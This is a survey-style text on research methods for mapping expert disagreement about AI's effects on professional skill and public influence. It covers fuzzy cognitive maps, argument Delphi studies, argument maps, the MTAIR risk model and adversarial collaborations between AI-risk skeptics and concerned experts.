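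B could still reach A's forecast by being more pessimistic about competition. If B gave the link from pressure to delegation a weight of 0.9 instead of 0.6, public influence on B's map would settle at −0.19, the same as on A's.

### What the numbers do not mean

The values have no units. They show that delegation rises, and that it rises further on A's map than on B's, but the difference of 0.19 doesn't correspond to any particular number of jobs or decisions. Likewise, a delegation value of 0.64 doesn't mean that AI makes 64% of decisions or that anything has a 64% chance of happening.

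Each step on these maps is one arrow, however long the change takes. Public influence changes three steps after delegation because three arrows separate them. A company might delegate a task within a week, while its staff take ten years to lose the skill, and both changes would count as one step. This is a serious limitation because the speed of change matters so much in this subject. Narayanan's main claim is about speed, and he could accept every arrow on A's map and still think that society has decades to adapt.

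A modeler who wants dates has to assume how fast each process runs. Sahoo reports a simulation in which human capacity reaches the point of no return within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years if governments adopt some of the standard safeguards. These figures come from the model's assumptions, because nobody has measured how fast institutions lose capacity after the arrival of AGI.

The choice of squashing function can matter more than the weights. *Advancing Explainable AI with Causal Analysis in Large-Scale Fuzzy Cognitive Maps* (2024) lists several common ones. One is a three-valued function that turns positive sums into 1 and negative sums into −1, and leaves 0 unchanged. Another is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that keeps values between 0 and 1. The next table shows the value of delegation on the same two maps with the same weights, first with pressure at 1 and then after pressure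 drops back to 0.

| Squashing function | A, pressure at 1 | B, pressure at 1 | A, pressure removed | B, pressure removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tanh | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| Three-valued | 1 | 1 | 1 | Alternates between 1 and −1 |
| Logistic | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.57 |

With tanh, everything returns to normal when the pressure ends, but with the three-valued function, delegation on A's map stays at its maximum because the loss of checking is enough to sustain it. Sahoo describes this kind of irreversible loss, but here it depends on a function that A never chose and may never have heard of. Experts should be asked directly whether they believe the loss would be permanent.

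On B's map, the three-valued function produces a limit cycle, meaning that the values repeat the same six-step sequence forever. Organizations delegate to AI, staff lose skill, nobody can check the AI, organizations pull back, skill recovers, and organizations delegate again. With tanh, the values on the same map settle and stop changing, so the cycle depends on the choice of function. The cycle is still plausible, and some industries may go through something like it.

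The logistic function puts B above A because a concept with no causes acting on it sits at 0.5 instead of 0. The ability to check AI is then always positive, so its negative link to delegation in A lowers delegation, while its positive link in B raises it. A fairer comparison is how much delegation rises when pressure goes from 0 to 1. The rise is 0.15 for A and 0.14 for B, which puts A back above B, but only slightly.

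Adigun, Panda and Kosko (2026), in *Combining Relevant Expert Knowledge Using Mixtures of Feedback Fuzzy Cognitive Maps*, also keep values between 0 and 1. Their map has 13 factors in stroke risk, and one of its runs ends in a limit cycle in which blood pressure and diabetes oscillate. The oscillation probably comes more from how the model switches concepts on and off than from anything that happens in patients. To test a way of mixing several maps into one, they made seven artificial experts by randomly deleting links, flipping signs and adding noise to the stroke map. One of the altered maps had a single fixed point, while another had two fixed points and a five-step limit cycle. This shows that changes to the links can alter the kind of long-run behavior as well as its size, but not how much real specialists differ, since the experts were artificial.

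Researchers should therefore repeat their runs with several functions and trust mainly the results that hold across them. In the example, with the logistic function, training still lowers delegation on A's map and raises it on B's. With the three-valued function, training changes nothing, because a push of 0.3 is too weak to change a −1.

### Maps of AI's effects made with experts

Maps that expert panels have drawn of AI's effects on skill or government are hard to find, though some may exist in reports that don't describe them as causal maps. Related studies from 2024 to 2026 show what drawing one would involve and where it could go wrong.

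*Artificial intelligence and the transformation of higher education institutions* presents a causal diagram of AI's effects on a university. The paper bases the diagram on the literature and its authors' own knowledge of the field, and uses feedback from other experts to check it. This is easier than convening a panel, but it has the same weakness as questionnaires. An expert who looks at a finished diagram may accept an arrow he would never have drawn himself, and is unlikely to notice every missing arrow.

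A panel of six professionals in Portugal drew a causal map for *Artificial intelligence, society 5.0 and smart city adaptation initiatives for businesses* (Gil, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026). Society 5.0 is the Japanese government's vision of a society that uses connected technology to meet people's needs. The panel included two managers who develop smart-city business, two information technology consultants, a marketing specialist and an analyst of renewable-energy mergers. All had more than ten years of experience.

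The six met online to answer the question of what could help companies adapt to AI and to these new kinds of city and society. Following a technique by Eden and Fran Ackermann, they wrote one idea on each note and marked obstacles with a minus. The researchers told them in advance that the map should have more than 100 concepts. Such a target encourages people to think beyond the obvious, but it may also lead them to add concepts they don't consider important.

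The question is how companies can adopt AI, so the concepts are things that help or hinder adoption. Loss of skill or of public influence would come up only if a panelist thought it hindered adoption. A panel on the effects of AI would need a different question, such as "What changes when an organization lets AI make more of its decisions?", and probably different people. Gil and colleagues chose their panelists for their practical knowledge, not to represent a larger group, and they acknowledge that the panelists' country and professions may have influenced which issues they stressed.

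The second part of their method would hide the dispute between A and B. It uses a technique called DEMATEL, in which each expert rates how strongly one factor influences another, from 0 (no influence) to 4 (very strong influence). The researcher averages the ratings and adds up the direct and indirect influences to see which factors mainly influence others and which are mainly influenced. The scale has no negative numbers, so it can't show whether one factor increases or decreases another. The minus signs on the panel's notes recorded only whether a factor helps or hinders adoption, not how factors affect each other. If A and B both gave the link from checking to delegation, the only one they dispute, a 3, the researcher would record perfect agreement.

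Gil and colleagues did allow for uncertainty. In their procedure, each judgment consists of three numbers between 0 and 1, for how far a claim is true, indeterminate and false. This resembles Lohn's proposal to ask separately about evidence for, evidence against, and ignorance, although here the three numbers need not add up to one. The researchers then convert them into a single score, which before rescaling is

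1 − √(((1 − T)² + I² + F²) / 3)

where T, I and F stand for truth, indeterminacy and falsity. An expert who answers T = 0.8, I = 0.2 and F = 0.1 gets a score of 0.83. So does an expert who answers T = 0.7 and puts both other numbers at zero. The single score no longer reveals which of them was unsure, so anyone who wants to study disagreement should keep the original three numbers.

*From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) deals more directly with the loss of skill. It studied clinical staff who used an AI planning tool called RadPlan. In the first of five workshops, participants mapped how they planned cases with and without the tool, and drew stick figures of "a day with RadPlan" to show which parts had become easier and which judgments still felt human. By the fourth workshop, the measures discussed included regular drills with the AI switched off and lists of fragile tasks that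 nobody should automate. The participants did not draw causal maps. A coder could read the drills as a positive link from practice to skill, the belief behind one of the links A and B share, but would be guessing at what the participants thought would happen without the drills.

The schedule of those workshops would suit causal mapping well. They ran from the second month of the study to the eleventh, and the researchers planned them to follow the change from early optimism to harms that build up unnoticed. In the first workshop, only a few people worried about "shortcuts creeping in". A causal map drawn that month might have had no arrow from delegation to skill, and without a later map the researchers would not have known whether the staff added one.

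## Repeated questionnaires that collect reasons: argument Delphi

The RadPlan team met the same staff five times in ten months, which few senior experts would have time for. Researchers can also send the same people repeated questionnaires, as Saeri and colleagues did in their Delphi survey of AI risks. In an ordinary Delphi, the anonymous rounds continue until the experts agree closely enough for a facilitator to combine their forecasts into one. Anonymity makes it easier for a junior researcher to contradict a professor and for the professor to concede. *The Delphi method*, a chapter of OTexts' online textbook, suggests using 5 to 20 experts, who also give reasons for their forecasts.

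Many Delphi studies left out the experts' reasons. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, the American institute where Delphi began, asked panelists who strongly disagreed with the majority to explain why. But they came to see the explanations as an obstacle to consensus, and later researchers found numbers much quicker to process. td-net's *Delphi*, a guide for researchers, recommends using the method to find out where experts agree and disagree, and the arguments behind both, and advises against using it to find consensus.

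### Three procedures in which reasons are the product

Murray Turoff, who worked on emergency planning for the US government, published the first account of his policy Delphi in 1970. In his chapter of Linstone and Turoff's *The Delphi Method* (1975), he writes that a policy question has no experts, "only informed advocates and referees". He therefore wanted the panel to produce the strongest opposing views and leave the decision to someone else.

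The full procedure takes five rounds, but most organizers reduce this to three or four by drafting the obvious options themselves. In the first round, panelists vote on these options, give the assumptions behind their votes and add options of their own. In the second, they see how everyone voted and why, rate the arguments and comment on them. In the third, they see the ratings and comments and vote again.

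Panelists rate each policy option for desirability and feasibility, and each supporting argument for importance and for confidence that it is true. A panelist may rate an argument as important even while thinking it false, because other people believe it. The scales have four steps and no neutral middle, though anyone may answer "no judgment". Organizers then report the options in order of desirability and the arguments for each option in order of importance. They also point out where the panel split into two camps, where votes were spread evenly, and where only a few people felt able to judge.

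In a 1970 study of civil defense, panelists chose sides by circling "could" or "could not" within a statement, then wrote their best arguments for the various sides. They received about 70 items and produced roughly eight times as much material.

Turoff noticed that people with strong views often need three rounds before they argue seriously. When they first see votes against them, they assume the others have misunderstood and write a brief correction. They start to write carefully and read their opponents' arguments only when the next questionnaire shows that the other side still disagrees. This is one practitioner's impression rather than a measurement, but it is a good reason to be wary of two-round studies of AI, where some experts find it hard to believe that informed people hold the opposite view.

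Osmo Kuusi, a Finnish futures researcher, built his argument Delphi on Turoff's approach. In *Expertise in the Future Use of Generic Technologies*, Kuusi (1999) drew it from three of his own studies, on household computer services, biotechnology and materials. Pihlainen, Kivinen and Lammintakanen (2016) later used the method in a Finnish study of hospital management, *Argumentoiva Delfoi-menetelmä tulevaisuuden johtamisosaamisen tutkimusmenetelmänä*. They invited 33 people, including managers, researchers, politicians and students. In each of three rounds, panelists had two weeks to rate statements about the future for probability and desirability, give their reasons and answer one another's comments. The moderator then had a week to pick out conflicting comments, quote them beneath the next round's statements and reword the statements.

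One first-round statement was that health professionals of various kinds, all with the same management training, would run hospitals in 2030. Of those who answered, 54% found this very or fairly desirable. One panelist hoped that people from outside health care would be managers too. Another replied that a hospital run on experience from a canning factory would be in trouble. By the third round, 88% found the statement desirable, so the panel appears to have moved toward agreement.

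But the statement had changed. The new version was that managers' competence rests on knowledge of both management and health care, which few people would oppose. It no longer directly addressed whether an outsider may run a hospital, the question that had divided the panel. Eight of the 33 people invited also did not take part in the last round. Pihlainen and colleagues noticed more disagreement in the comments than in the ratings. They suggest that people may put things more mildly on a scale than in words, that the statements may have been poor at separating views, or that opinion may really have converged. Turoff's rule of entering a reworded statement as a new item would have helped here. If the organizers also keep the old item, they can compare votes on the same wording.

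The moderator needs a week to sort comments, which limits the size of such a panel. In 2015, Şadi Evren Şeker published a computerized version of argument Delphi. The Dynamic Argumentative Delphi, which a Romanian team developed for national planning projects, automates the sorting with simple rules. A participant opens a web page with one statement and two or three starter arguments. She enters an estimate, such as the year in which the statement will come true, and must support it by selecting arguments from the list or adding her own, usually up to two or three. The software adds new arguments to the list and orders them by the number of people who chose them. Participants can come back and revise their answers, so separate rounds are not necessary.

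The European Commission used this procedure in BOHEMIA, a project to prepare its research program. The questionnaire had 147 statements about the future. For each, participants chose a date between 2025 and "after 2040", or "never" or "I don't know", and selected or wrote arguments. Once at least 15 people had answered, participants could return, compare their own date with everyone else's, and keep or change it. The organizers grouped the statements by whether at least 60% of participants expected them by 2030, in 2035 or later, or never. Statements without such a majority went into a class with unclear timing, which would be the most interesting class for someone studying disagreement.

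### One statement through three rounds

Suppose a researcher asks a panel of 20, including experts A and B, to assess the statement "Routine use of AI will leave professionals unable to check its output." In the first round, panelists rate how likely this is by 2040 on a four-point scale with no midpoint, and give their reasons. Eleven choose "likely" or "very likely" and nine choose "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

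Expert A writes that people who let AI do a task get out of practice. Expert B agrees but still votes "unlikely", because he thinks organizations will reduce their use of AI before their staff lose the ability to check it. The researcher merges answers that make the same point and sends back an anonymous list of five reasons.

In the second round, the panelists rate each reason for importance and confidence, and write rebuttals. A replies to B that nearly accurate tools make so few visible mistakes that an organization will not notice the problem until something goes badly wrong. In the third round, everyone sees these responses, and B replies that regulators could test staff with cases whose answers are already known. The panel then votes and rates the reasons again, and the researcher publishes the following record.

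| Reason | Side | Call it important | Confident it is true | Main reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who stop doing a task get out of practice | For | 17 | 16 | Regular work without AI would prevent this |
| New staff never learn the task in the first place | For | 15 | 12 | Professional schools can insist that they do |
| Organizations pull back when staff cannot check | Against | 14 | 7 | Visible mistakes are too rare to warn them |
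| Checking takes less skill than doing the task | Against | 12 | 9 | Not when the mistake looks plausible |
| Insurers will demand staff who can check | Against | 3 | 3 | None |

The final vote is 12 to 8. An ordinary Delphi might report only that the panel considers the statement likely, leaving out most of what the panelists said. Fourteen of them think it matters whether organizations pull back, but only seven are confident that organizations do, so evidence on that point could change many votes. A and B also dispute this link on their causal maps.

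Only three people took up the argument about insurers, so a researcher who published only the most popular reasons would have cut it. But nobody has rebutted the argument, and its mechanism is missing from both experts' maps. The record should also include how many people still think the statement is unlikely, in this case eight, and their reasons, because they may be right.

Even this record doesn't contain anyone's complete causal model. A's reason leads to the statement only if one also believes that people who are out of practice cannot check. Suppose the researcher had asked about that step separately and 13 panelists were confident of it. If 16 of the 20 panelists were confident of the first step, between 9 (16 + 13 − 20) and 13 would accept both. Publishing each panelist's full set of answers anonymously would show the exact number, provided the panel is large enough to keep people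 from being recognized.

Turoff warns against asking people to vote on two claims at once, because nobody can tell which one a "no" refers to. He makes an exception for statements of the form "if A, then B", which researchers need when asking about a causal link. For example, "If staff get out of practice, they will miss more of the AI's mistakes" is a better item than "Staff will get out of practice and miss more mistakes". The list of reasons also doesn't show how a rebuttal bears on the other reasons, as a diagram of the arguments would.

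### Whether reasons improve judgments

Gene Rowe and George Wright tested the effect of reasons in a 1996 experiment. Some panels answered the same forecasting questions again without feedback, some first saw statistics on the group's forecasts, and some first saw other members' reasons. People who saw reasons were less inclined to change their forecasts, but when they did, the new forecasts tended to be more accurate. The larger changes in the other panels didn't bring the same improvement. In an experiment Roger Best published in 1974, adding reasons to the statistics made a panel more accurate on one of two questions.

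This makes sense, because someone who sees only that the group's median is 40% learns how far her estimate is from it but nothing about who is right. The evidence is thin, though. *Expert Opinions in Forecasting* (2001) points out that laboratory studies of Delphi often ask panelists for a single number and leave out written justifications, which limits how far their findings apply to the full procedure. Experimenters also need questions whose answers they can look up, which rules out questions such as whether professionals will be able to check AI in 2040.

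Researchers can't use agreement as a substitute for accuracy. Birko, Dove and Özdemir (2015), in *Evaluation of Nine Consensus Indices in Delphi Foresight Research*, simulated a three-round Delphi in which the experts had no reasons at all. Each simulated expert began with a random rating from 1 to 10. In each later round, the expert moved toward the average m of the nearest cluster of opinion:

new rating = c × m + (1 − c) × old rating

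Here c measures how readily the expert conforms, from 0 for someone who never changes their answer to 1 for someone who adopts the cluster's average. With c = 0.5, an expert who gave a 9 near a cluster averaging 7 moves to 8.

Birko and colleagues ran the simulation 1,000 times for each setting. As c varied from 0 to 1, the typical share of pairs of experts who gave the same rating varied by 48 percentage points, while the number of questions had little effect. Conformity alone can therefore produce considerable agreement. The simulation cannot show how much real panelists conform, but an organizer could get some idea by asking people who change their vote which argument changed their mind. Answering should be optional, because people find it easier to back down in a Delphi when they don't have to explain why.

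The simulation also allowed for more than one cluster of opinion. If half the panel rates a statement 2 and the other half rates it 9, the average of 5.5 is far from everyone's rating. Birko and colleagues prefer to identify the clusters. The organizer of an argument Delphi could then list each cluster's reasons.

### Short comments, popular arguments and moderators

The comments that Saeri and colleagues published contain several mechanisms, such as people losing their suspicion of tools that are nearly always right. In an argument Delphi, the researchers would have sent these comments back to the panelists and asked them to rate each one, to learn how many accepted it.

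That would have been a lot of work for the panel. There were about 100 comments, three to five on each of 24 risks, and rating each for importance and confidence would have meant about 200 more answers per person. A study limited to delegation and skill could do it more easily. In *The art in policy Delphi practice*, Vicente Oliva (2026) reviewed 164 papers that used policy Delphi and describes the same trade-off, in which long questionnaires can drive people away between rounds but very short ones risk superficial answers. She suggests that workshops afterward may make up for some of the missing depth.

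Interviewing experts beforehand can also help. For a 2020 study of relations between Africa and Europe, commissioned by the German development ministry, researchers interviewed 38 experts and used their answers to write 22 statements, some of which could contradict one another. Ninety people then rated the statements online and gave reasons. In a study of AI, interviewers could ask each expert to go through the whole chain from delegation to public influence, then turn each step into a separate statement. The panel would then rate links that at least one expert believes in, and the researchers would know which links belong to the same chain.

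When software lists the most popular arguments first, more people see an argument that gets a few early votes, and it may collect more votes for that reason. Organizers of these studies report that participants faced with a long list are tempted to choose whatever is already popular. They also worried that their own starter arguments would steer people, but nearly all of those arguments ended up in the middle or near the bottom of the list. So participants add and choose other arguments, although without a comparison group nobody can say how much the order influenced them. A simple precaution would be to shuffle the list for each participant and hide the vote counts until they have chosen.

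The moderator's influence is harder to remove. A moderator who merges "people get lazy" with "people get out of practice" is treating motivation and skill as the same thing, when a causal map would show them as two concepts. Turoff recommends at least two organizers who can check each other, one of whom knows the subject without being committed to a side. He also describes a study by the National Industrial Conference Board, an American business research group, that printed its distinguished panelists' comments in full, which made the useful ideas hard to find. Pihlainen and colleagues used a better method. Their moderator chose a few quotations for each new round but also put all the answers on the study's website, where panelists could see what had been left out.

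## Diagrams of the arguments about AI

Even if the organizers of an argument Delphi publish every reason and reply, readers still have to work out what the conclusion depends on. An argument map shows this directly by diagramming which claims support or attack which others. People easily confuse argument maps with causal maps because both use boxes and arrows.

### Reasons and causes

Suppose someone forecasts that AI will create as many jobs as it destroys, because past automation created jobs. An argument map has an arrow from that reason to the forecast, but a causal map does not, because the jobs that tractors and cash machines created will not cause AI to create any. If historians discovered that they had miscounted those jobs, we would have less reason to believe the forecast, but AI's effect on jobs would be the same.

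A and B both draw the causal claim "delegating decisions to AI reduces skill" as a link. On an argument map, the whole link becomes a single claim that needs its own support, such as a study comparing staff who delegate with staff who don't. A causal map has no place for that study, so a reader can't tell whether a link is based on an experiment or a hunch.

Arrows on an argument map and a causal map can point in opposite directions. If staff miss errors that a researcher has planted in an AI system's output, this is a reason to think they have lost skill, so the arrow on an argument map runs from the missed errors to the lost skill, and the arrow on a causal map runs the other way.

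*Why They Disagree* (2025) analyzes public disputes about AI risk and labels each premise as factual, causal or a forecast. It labels the claim that automation leads to disenfranchisement and unequal education as causal, and the claim that automation is beneficial on average as factual. The second label is debatable, since that claim is also about automation's effects.

Notation can hide the difference between an argument for a claim and a cause of an event. In one way of writing arguments as indented text, each indented line supports or attacks the line above it. Meyer's thesis chapter, *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, keeps this layout but makes each indented line a cause of the line above. A diagram that mixes the two uses should label every arrow with the relation it represents.

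### Mapping a meeting while it happens

In 1970, Werner Kunz and Horst Rittel proposed issue-based information systems, or IBIS, which record a discussion as questions, positions that answer them, and arguments for and against each position. Rittel intended them for what he called "wicked problems", which Dr. Dobb's, a magazine for programmers, describes as novel problems with no single right answer, although some answers are better than others. How far to let AI make decisions is one such problem.

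Jeff Conklin later built dialogue mapping on IBIS. CogNexus' *A Tool for Wicked Problems* describes how a facilitator types what people say into an IBIS diagram that everyone can see on a screen. Participants can speak in any order. If someone objects to an idea from half an hour ago, the facilitator attaches the objection to that idea. Speakers can immediately correct the facilitator's mistakes. Part of a map from a meeting with A and B might look like this, with positions labeled "ideas", as Conklin's institute calls them.

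- Question: What do organizations do when their staff can no longer check the AI?
  - Idea: They delegate more to it.
    - Pro: People trust a tool that is nearly always right.
    - Con: A hospital would stop using it for diagnosis.
  - Idea: They delegate less to it.
    - Pro: Nobody wants to answer for a decision they cannot review.
    - Con: Managers may not know that their staff have lost the ability.
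- Question: Do we mean official procedures or what tired staff actually do?

Neither A nor B asked the last question. CogNexus considers hearing such hidden questions behind people's comments to be the facilitator's highest skill. A researcher who compared the two experts' finished causal maps might also notice that "delegation" has two meanings, but in a meeting the experts can say which one they meant.

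CogNexus also reports that people repeat themselves less once they can see their point on the screen, and that groups come away with a better shared understanding. But the institute promotes the method, and it doesn't support these claims with a comparison to ordinary meetings. Dialogue mapping also lacks the anonymity of a Delphi, so a junior researcher who disagrees with a professor has to say so in front of her.

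The arguments on such a map leave assumptions unstated, and *Knowledge Cartography for mapping wicked problems*, from UTS CIC at the University of Technology Sydney, points out that everyday arguments carry many of these. For example, trust in a tool supports A's idea only if people who trust the tool also hand it more decisions, an assumption that nobody in the meeting wrote down.

### Seven posters on whether computers can think

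Robert Horn and three colleagues mapped a much longer argument about AI. From 1992 to 1997 they read over 400 articles and books on machine intelligence, and in 1998 they published seven posters, each three feet by four, under the title *Can Computers Think?* Horn explains in *Using Argumentation Analysis To Examine History And Status Of A Major Debate* (1998) that he wanted to find out whether anyone could map so large a debate and whether the result would help students, teachers and scholars. McBride, a member of the team, reports that they had almost 600 claims in 1997. The published maps have 801 arguments, sorted into 77 regions.

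The maps show that people who give the same answer may disagree about nearly everything else. One poster covers whether computers have to be conscious to think, and another covers whether thinking computers are mathematically possible. A proof that they are mathematically possible would not change the mind of someone who says computers can't think because they lack consciousness.

Because the team worked from publications, it could include people it could never have interviewed, such as Alan Turing, who died in 1954. But the team also had to decide for itself what each author was claiming.

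Saygin (2001), in *Review of Horn, R. et.al. Mapping Great Debates*, describes how hard it was for students and researchers to find the scattered literature on AI, and a set of maps helps with that. The blog Open to Persuasion, in *Can computers think?* (2007), called the posters a masterpiece. This praise shows that readers liked the maps, but not that the maps improved anyone's reasoning. The team had moved on to mapping debates about consciousness by the spring of 1999, according to a talk notice, *Can Computers Think?* (1999). An updated edition is hard to find. One of the posters covers whether connectionist networks can think. Today's language models are networks of that type, so the 1998 poster lacks most of the relevant evidence.

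### A map that joins arguments and causes

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project began with a diagram of the main disagreements about AI safety that Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah drew in 2019. In *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), Clarke, Cottier and five colleagues extended the diagram, using a literature review and advice from experts, to show how the hypotheses and disagreements about catastrophic AI risk depend on one another. According to Analytica, whose software they used, the report has an introduction and seven chapters, on subjects that range from analogies with other kinds of intelligence to AI takeover.

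An arrow in this model means that information about the first item changes the probability of the second, so it can represent either a cause or a piece of evidence. For example, the model divides a project's budget by the price of computing to get the computing power available, and a bigger budget would buy more. The model also uses facts about human evolution to estimate how hard it is to produce intelligence. Those facts are evidence about future machines but don't affect them. The team warned that the model is not strictly causal.

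This makes it possible to calculate one probability from both kinds of material. But someone who wants to change the outcome can't tell from an arrow alone whether acting on the first item would affect the second.

The model has no feedback loops either, because its arrows may never lead back to where they started. Neither A nor B could draw their loop in it. A modeler could get around this by giving each concept a date, so that delegation in 2030 reduces skill in 2032, which affects checking in 2034 and delegation in 2036. The team acknowledged that the missing loops could matter, for instance if early AI speeds up economic growth. MTAIR includes "creeping" loss of control, in which no AI system or group seizes power, but it would have most trouble representing the self-reinforcing change in that scenario.

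Work on the model also revealed a problem with vocabulary. Asking experts when "high-level machine intelligence" will arrive is of little use if they understand the term differently or reject it. So the team designed an exercise in which people sort cards with AI terms into groups, explain their choices and add missing terms. When the team described the exercise, they had tried it only internally and hadn't worked out how to summarize the results except in long discussions. Researchers studying delegation could use the exercise before anyone draws a map.

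One reader thought the work deserved far more attention and suspected that its length and density put people off. Another looked for a legible version of the full diagram and couldn't find one. Aryeh Englander, one of the seven, has continued the project with help from the software company and is trying to quantify parts of it. Meyer writes that the models started going out of date as soon as they were built and that updating them meant rebuilding them almost completely. Meyer has since tried using language models to do the extraction instead.

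### Smaller maps from 2025 and 2026

*We made a map of the doom debate* (Herrington, Hindoian and colleagues, 2026) presents a much smaller map, built by nine participants in AI Safety Camp, a research program. It is a website where people enter their own probabilities into a tree with four branching points. The first separates worlds in which AI makes a catastrophe more likely from worlds in which it doesn't. Someone who gives the first kind of world 80%, and who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% there and 2% elsewhere, gets an overall chance of catastrophe of 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.02, or 8.4%. The other three branching points cover whether the danger comes mostly from one AI system, whether that system has an internal model of the danger, and whether it expects the danger to occur.

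While building the tree, the team separated AI systems that predict the harm from those that don't. This made them realize they had neglected cases in which a powerful and otherwise well-behaved AI makes a mistake, and they came to consider such cases significantly more likely.

Herrington and colleagues wanted a structure that everyone could accept whatever their views, so they built it from mathematical statements. The drawback is that the tree contains no reasons. Several readers still objected to its questions. One found the branch about the internal model irrelevant and said the tree lacked questions about how fast AI will advance and whether governments will take the risk seriously, but admitted that too many questions would make it unwieldy. The site also offers ready-made worldviews of prominent people, who have not endorsed them. An AI system estimated these worldviews from the people's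 public statements. They are useful for trying out the site, but they are not those people's own judgments.

A user can replace "existential catastrophe" with another danger, such as the public losing most of its influence. But the tree branches further only if one AI system is the main source of danger. Gradual disempowerment involves many AI systems in many firms and governments, so nearly the whole argument for it would be in a single box.

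Philosophers have tried a simpler approach, reducing an argument to a few premises and asking which one each opponent rejects. *AI Survival Stories* (2025) uses two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. In every scenario where humanity might survive, one of these premises is false. The same method would work for slower change. Someone who expects firms to delegate little to AI and someone who expects them to delegate a lot without harm would both predict that people keep their influence, but they reject different premises. *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* (2026) reconstructs three skeptics' arguments, including one that relies on checkpoints at which people could intervene. Kulveit and colleagues would dispute that premise for gradual change, because they doubt that people will notice and act in time.

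### Evidence from classrooms

Most of the evidence that argument mapping improves reasoning comes from students, and it is best compared with the effect of teaching critical thinking by any method. *Critical Thinking as an Instructional Goal* (2023), a short review from the Clearing House Unterricht in Munich, summarizes a 2015 meta-analysis by Abrami and colleagues, who found an average effect of 0.30 standard deviations. That would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 62nd percentile.

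Courses that use mapping seem to do better than this. *The Effectiveness of Instruction in Critical Thinking*, a book chapter, reports small gains from traditional courses, moderate gains from courses with computer tutoring or writing practice, and the largest gains mainly from courses built on computer-assisted argument mapping. But the mapping courses also involve a lot of practice. Tim van Gelder, who developed a well-known one in Melbourne, considers practice its most important part. In *How do you help your students to achieve really worthwhile gains* (2006), he complains that outside researchers test the method without enough practice, or without good enough practice, and then usually fail to match his results. He may be right, but their results would still suggest that the diagrams alone help less than the full course.

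Measured gains also vary with study design. In the meta-analysis by Abrami and colleagues, studies that only compared students before and after teaching had an average effect size of 0.39, against 0.30 for randomized experiments. Crudele and Raffaghelli, in *Promoting Critical Thinking Through Argument Mapping*, report gains among Italian university students, but they tested one group over four days with no control group. Some of the improvement may have come from taking similar tests repeatedly.

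A related result gives less reason to hope that experts will learn about AI by mapping arguments. The Clearing House Unterricht also summarizes a 2014 meta-analysis by Wecker and Fischer, with 1,235 participants, of computer programs in which students argue together. Argument skills improved by 0.39 standard deviations, but knowledge of the subject did not improve. Senior researchers presumably have less to gain in argument skills than undergraduates do. They could still gain an understanding of why a colleague disagrees, which a critical thinking test doesn't measure.

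### Size, age and weight

Dividing a large map can keep it readable. Horn's team used regions, and MTAIR used modules that open into smaller diagrams. This helps readers who want only one part, but it helps less when a claim in one module depends on something in another, as many claims do in arguments about society.

Some parts of a map are easier to update than others. MTAIR's budget estimates start from the cost of the most expensive AI project of 2021, and anyone can replace that number. A new argument is harder to add, because someone has to decide which existing claims it supports or counts against. The objection that maps go out of date is therefore strongest against maps that nobody is assigned to maintain.

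Argument maps show less clearly how much depends on a disputed claim. Suppose a conclusion has two supporting claims, each with an independent 50% chance of being true. If the conclusion requires both, its probability is 25%, and refuting one claim reduces it to zero. If either claim is enough, the probability is 75%, and refuting one reduces it to 50%. A map with just an arrow from each claim to the conclusion looks the same in both cases. MTAIR's diagrams can mark the difference with small "and" and "or" squares, and the doom debate website goes further by calculating how far each disputed number moves a person's total.

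Researchers could keep the causal map of delegation and skill small and attach a separate argument map to each disputed link. A and B would need only one argument map, on whether weaker checking leads to more or less delegation. It would hold the reasons and studies on both sides, and researchers could add a new study to it without redrawing the rest.

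## Disputes arranged between skeptics and concerned experts

An adversarial collaboration is a joint study in which people who disagree decide in advance what would count as evidence between them, usually with help from a neutral third person. A and B would have to say what would change their minds about their disputed link, which they could avoid doing in an argument map even if they filled it with reasons for and against the link.

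*Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (2001), by Barbara Mellers, Ralph Hertwig and Daniel Kahneman, is an early example of an arranged dispute. After reading a description of a politically active woman called Linda, many people think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Hertwig thought the error would vanish if researchers worded the question more clearly and asked how many of 100 such women are bank tellers and how many are feminist bank tellers. Kahneman doubted part of this. The two agreed on a set of experiments, with Mellers as arbiter. The error vanished in some versions and remained in others, and the two men interpreted the results differently.

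The Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that runs courses on reasoning, teaches a conversation technique with a similar aim called double crux. A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's view of the main issue. In a double crux, two people look for a question that is a crux for both of them. For A and B, that question might be whether hospitals cut back on AI when their doctors can no longer check it.

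Participants in adversarial collaborations seldom describe switching sides. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% said they had not, and 41% gave answers the researchers classed as "complicated". One participant in the last group said the joint studies had shown when each side's intuition holds. That would be a very good result for a causal map, because a link can be positive under some conditions and negative under others.

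Most such projects depend on data that the two sides can collect now. For example, *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity* (Bowes, 2025) reports two studies with 6,181 Americans that tested three rival hypotheses about political ideology and people's willingness to update their beliefs on evidence. Even when such data are available, the tests that both sides accept may cover only peripheral predictions, a risk noted in *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, which comes from a collaboration between supporters of rival theories of consciousness. In disputes about the long-run effects of AI, the two sides can't collect data from 2100, so they have to look for earlier signs.

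### Eight weeks of argument about extinction

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) first brought AI experts and generalists together to debate in a 2022 tournament. The generalists were "superforecasters", people with exceptional records in forecasting competitions. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the experts were more pessimistic, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views. Some readers suspected the superforecasters had never properly taken in the arguments. Others thought the experts spent too much time with people who agreed with them.

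FRI therefore ran a smaller and more intensive study in April and May 2023. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report recruiting 11 skeptics who had put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%, and 11 concerned participants whom they expected to put the risk of catastrophe above 10%. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, had recommended many of them. The two groups differed in profession as well as opinion, which makes it hard to tell what caused their disagreement.

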